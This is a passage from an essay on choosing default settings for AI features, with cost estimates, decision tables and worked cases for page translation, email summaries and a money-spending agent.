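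The same research also found that designs steering people towards worse options widened the gap. So the argument about disadvantaged users supports default-on only if the feature is good for them, and a company can't infer that from enthusiasts' reactions.

Default-on also gives summaries to 44 million people who don't want them. It adds 844 million summaries a month. If one in a thousand is wrong and each error costs $5, the extra errors cost about $4.2 million a month, or about 10 cents for each of the 44 million people who gain a feature they want. Default-on is therefore better than default-off if the people who want summaries value them at least 10 cents a month more than the others dislike them. If the average error cost $500, the difference would have to be nearly $10 a month.

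Default-on is harder to justify when the alternative is a required choice. If everyone answered correctly, a required choice would give summaries to the same 50 million people who want them and spare the other 44 million. Default-on is then better only if many people would answer wrongly or if being asked is itself a burden, and both can happen. If a phone asked about 20 AI features during setup, its owner would learn to press "Continue" without considering each question.

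The number of errors is only one reason to leave a feature off by default. People who keep a default haven't necessarily agreed to it, and those who never asked for a feature have less reason to watch for its mistakes. Default-off also limits harm to people who aren't users, such as those whose messages an AI rewrites or whose photographs it alters. A required choice doesn't solve the problem for them, because the company asks the user instead. With Meta's image tool, the person in the picture was the one whose consent mattered.

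### A decision table

The table applies where the law leaves the developer free to choose. It compares the five properties of a feature that matter most to the choice.

| Question | Points to on | Points to a required choice | Points to off |
|---|---|---|---|
| How severe is a plausible failure? | Costs a few minutes | Costs something the user can understand and accept | Causes injury or a large financial loss |
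| Can the user reverse it? | Yes, with one click | Yes, with some effort | No, or only with someone else's agreement |
| How visible is it? | Obvious on the screen | Visible to someone who checks the source | Appears much later or never |
| Does it affect other people? | Hardly | Yes, but they can see it and object | Yes, and they can't refuse or don't know |
| Is there an automatic check? | Yes, and tests show it stops most serious failures | Yes, but it misses many | No |

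One bad answer can outweigh four good ones, so the choice shouldn't depend on how many answers fall in each column. If a feature could fail in a way that is both severe and irreversible, it should stay off until the developer has checked enough uses to support the belief that such failures are rare. If failures are invisible and there is no automatic check, the feature should not be on by default, because wide use would cause harm without providing much information. If the people at risk aren't users, the developer needs their consent or a design that doesn't affect them.

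If a feature passes those tests, the choice between turning it on by default and asking users to decide depends on how much their preferences differ and whether they can judge the feature before trying it. If their preferences differ widely, the developer should ask, and should leave the feature off for anyone who doesn't answer.

### Translation, summaries and spending

The next table applies these questions to three features. The first is a translation tool for public web pages in languages the user has not listed as ones they read. The second is the hypothetical email service's summaries. The third lets an agent pay for things while it carries out a task, such as planning a trip.

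| | Page translation | Message summaries | Agent that spends money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Low for most pages, high for medicines or contracts | Mostly low, with an occasional missed deadline | Up to the spending limit |
| Reversibility | The original is one click away | The thread is one click away, but a reply already sent is not | Some purchases are refundable |
| Visibility | Garbled text is obvious, a fluent error is not | Low | The charge appears, perhaps weeks later |
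| Other people | The page's author | Everyone who wrote in the thread | Sellers and anyone sharing the account |
| Automatic check | Can compare names and numbers | Can compare the summary with the thread | Can enforce a limit, but judges purchases less well |
| Starting setting | On | Required choice | Off, with a limit of zero |

Translation can be on by default because most readers would otherwise get a page they can't read, and their preferences probably differ little. The translated page should have a clear label and a button to show the original, so that readers don't blame the author for the AI's mistakes. Translation should be off by default for pages behind a login if it means sending a bank statement or a medical record to the developer.

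The developer should reverse this decision if a review of randomly chosen pages finds serious errors, such as a changed dose or a missing "not", more often than the limit it set before launch. Because reliability varies, the developer should check each pair of languages separately and turn off automatic translation only for the pairs that fail. It should also reverse the decision if an experiment shows that people who get translations automatically understand pages less well than people who get a button to request them.

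The best setting for message summaries is less clear. People differ in whether they want summaries, they know their own habits better than the developer does, and errors are hard to notice. These reasons favour asking users to choose once, with a sample summary shown beside the thread it came from. The sample should include a mistake, since a perfect one would make the feature look more reliable than it is.

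The developer could turn summaries on by default if most people who decline them but later agree to a two-week trial keep them, and if starting them on hardly reduces the share of planted errors people catch in a randomised test. The cost of the errors found in review should also stay below the benefit when the 10-cent calculation is repeated with measured figures. Summaries should be off by default if reviewers find costly errors that readers miss, or if people answer the question too quickly to have read the sample. Summaries of news alerts should be off by default regardless, because Apple's experience showed that false ones can harm publishers, who have no say in the setting.

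The agent needs the strictest setting because its mistakes cost money before anyone has checked them. If the spending limit starts at zero, people who want this feature have to set a figure themselves. Software should enforce that limit as a fixed rule. Approval prompts alone are not enough, since participants in Yan's study often approved actions that went beyond their request. The agent should stop and ask before spending above the limit or paying for anything non-refundable, and it should treat silence as a refusal.

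Before asking every user during setup whether to allow small, refundable purchases, the developer would need a long record of purchases by people who opted in. If the developer can accept one unwanted purchase in 100,000, the rule of three requires 300,000 checked purchases with none unwanted, and the result applies only to similar users and shops. The developer should also confirm that refunds arrive in practice, because a refund that takes an hour on the phone only partly reverses the purchase. If text on a website is confirmed to have tricked the agent into buying something, even once, the developer should suspend the agent's spending for all users, including those who opted in, until the vulnerability is fixed.
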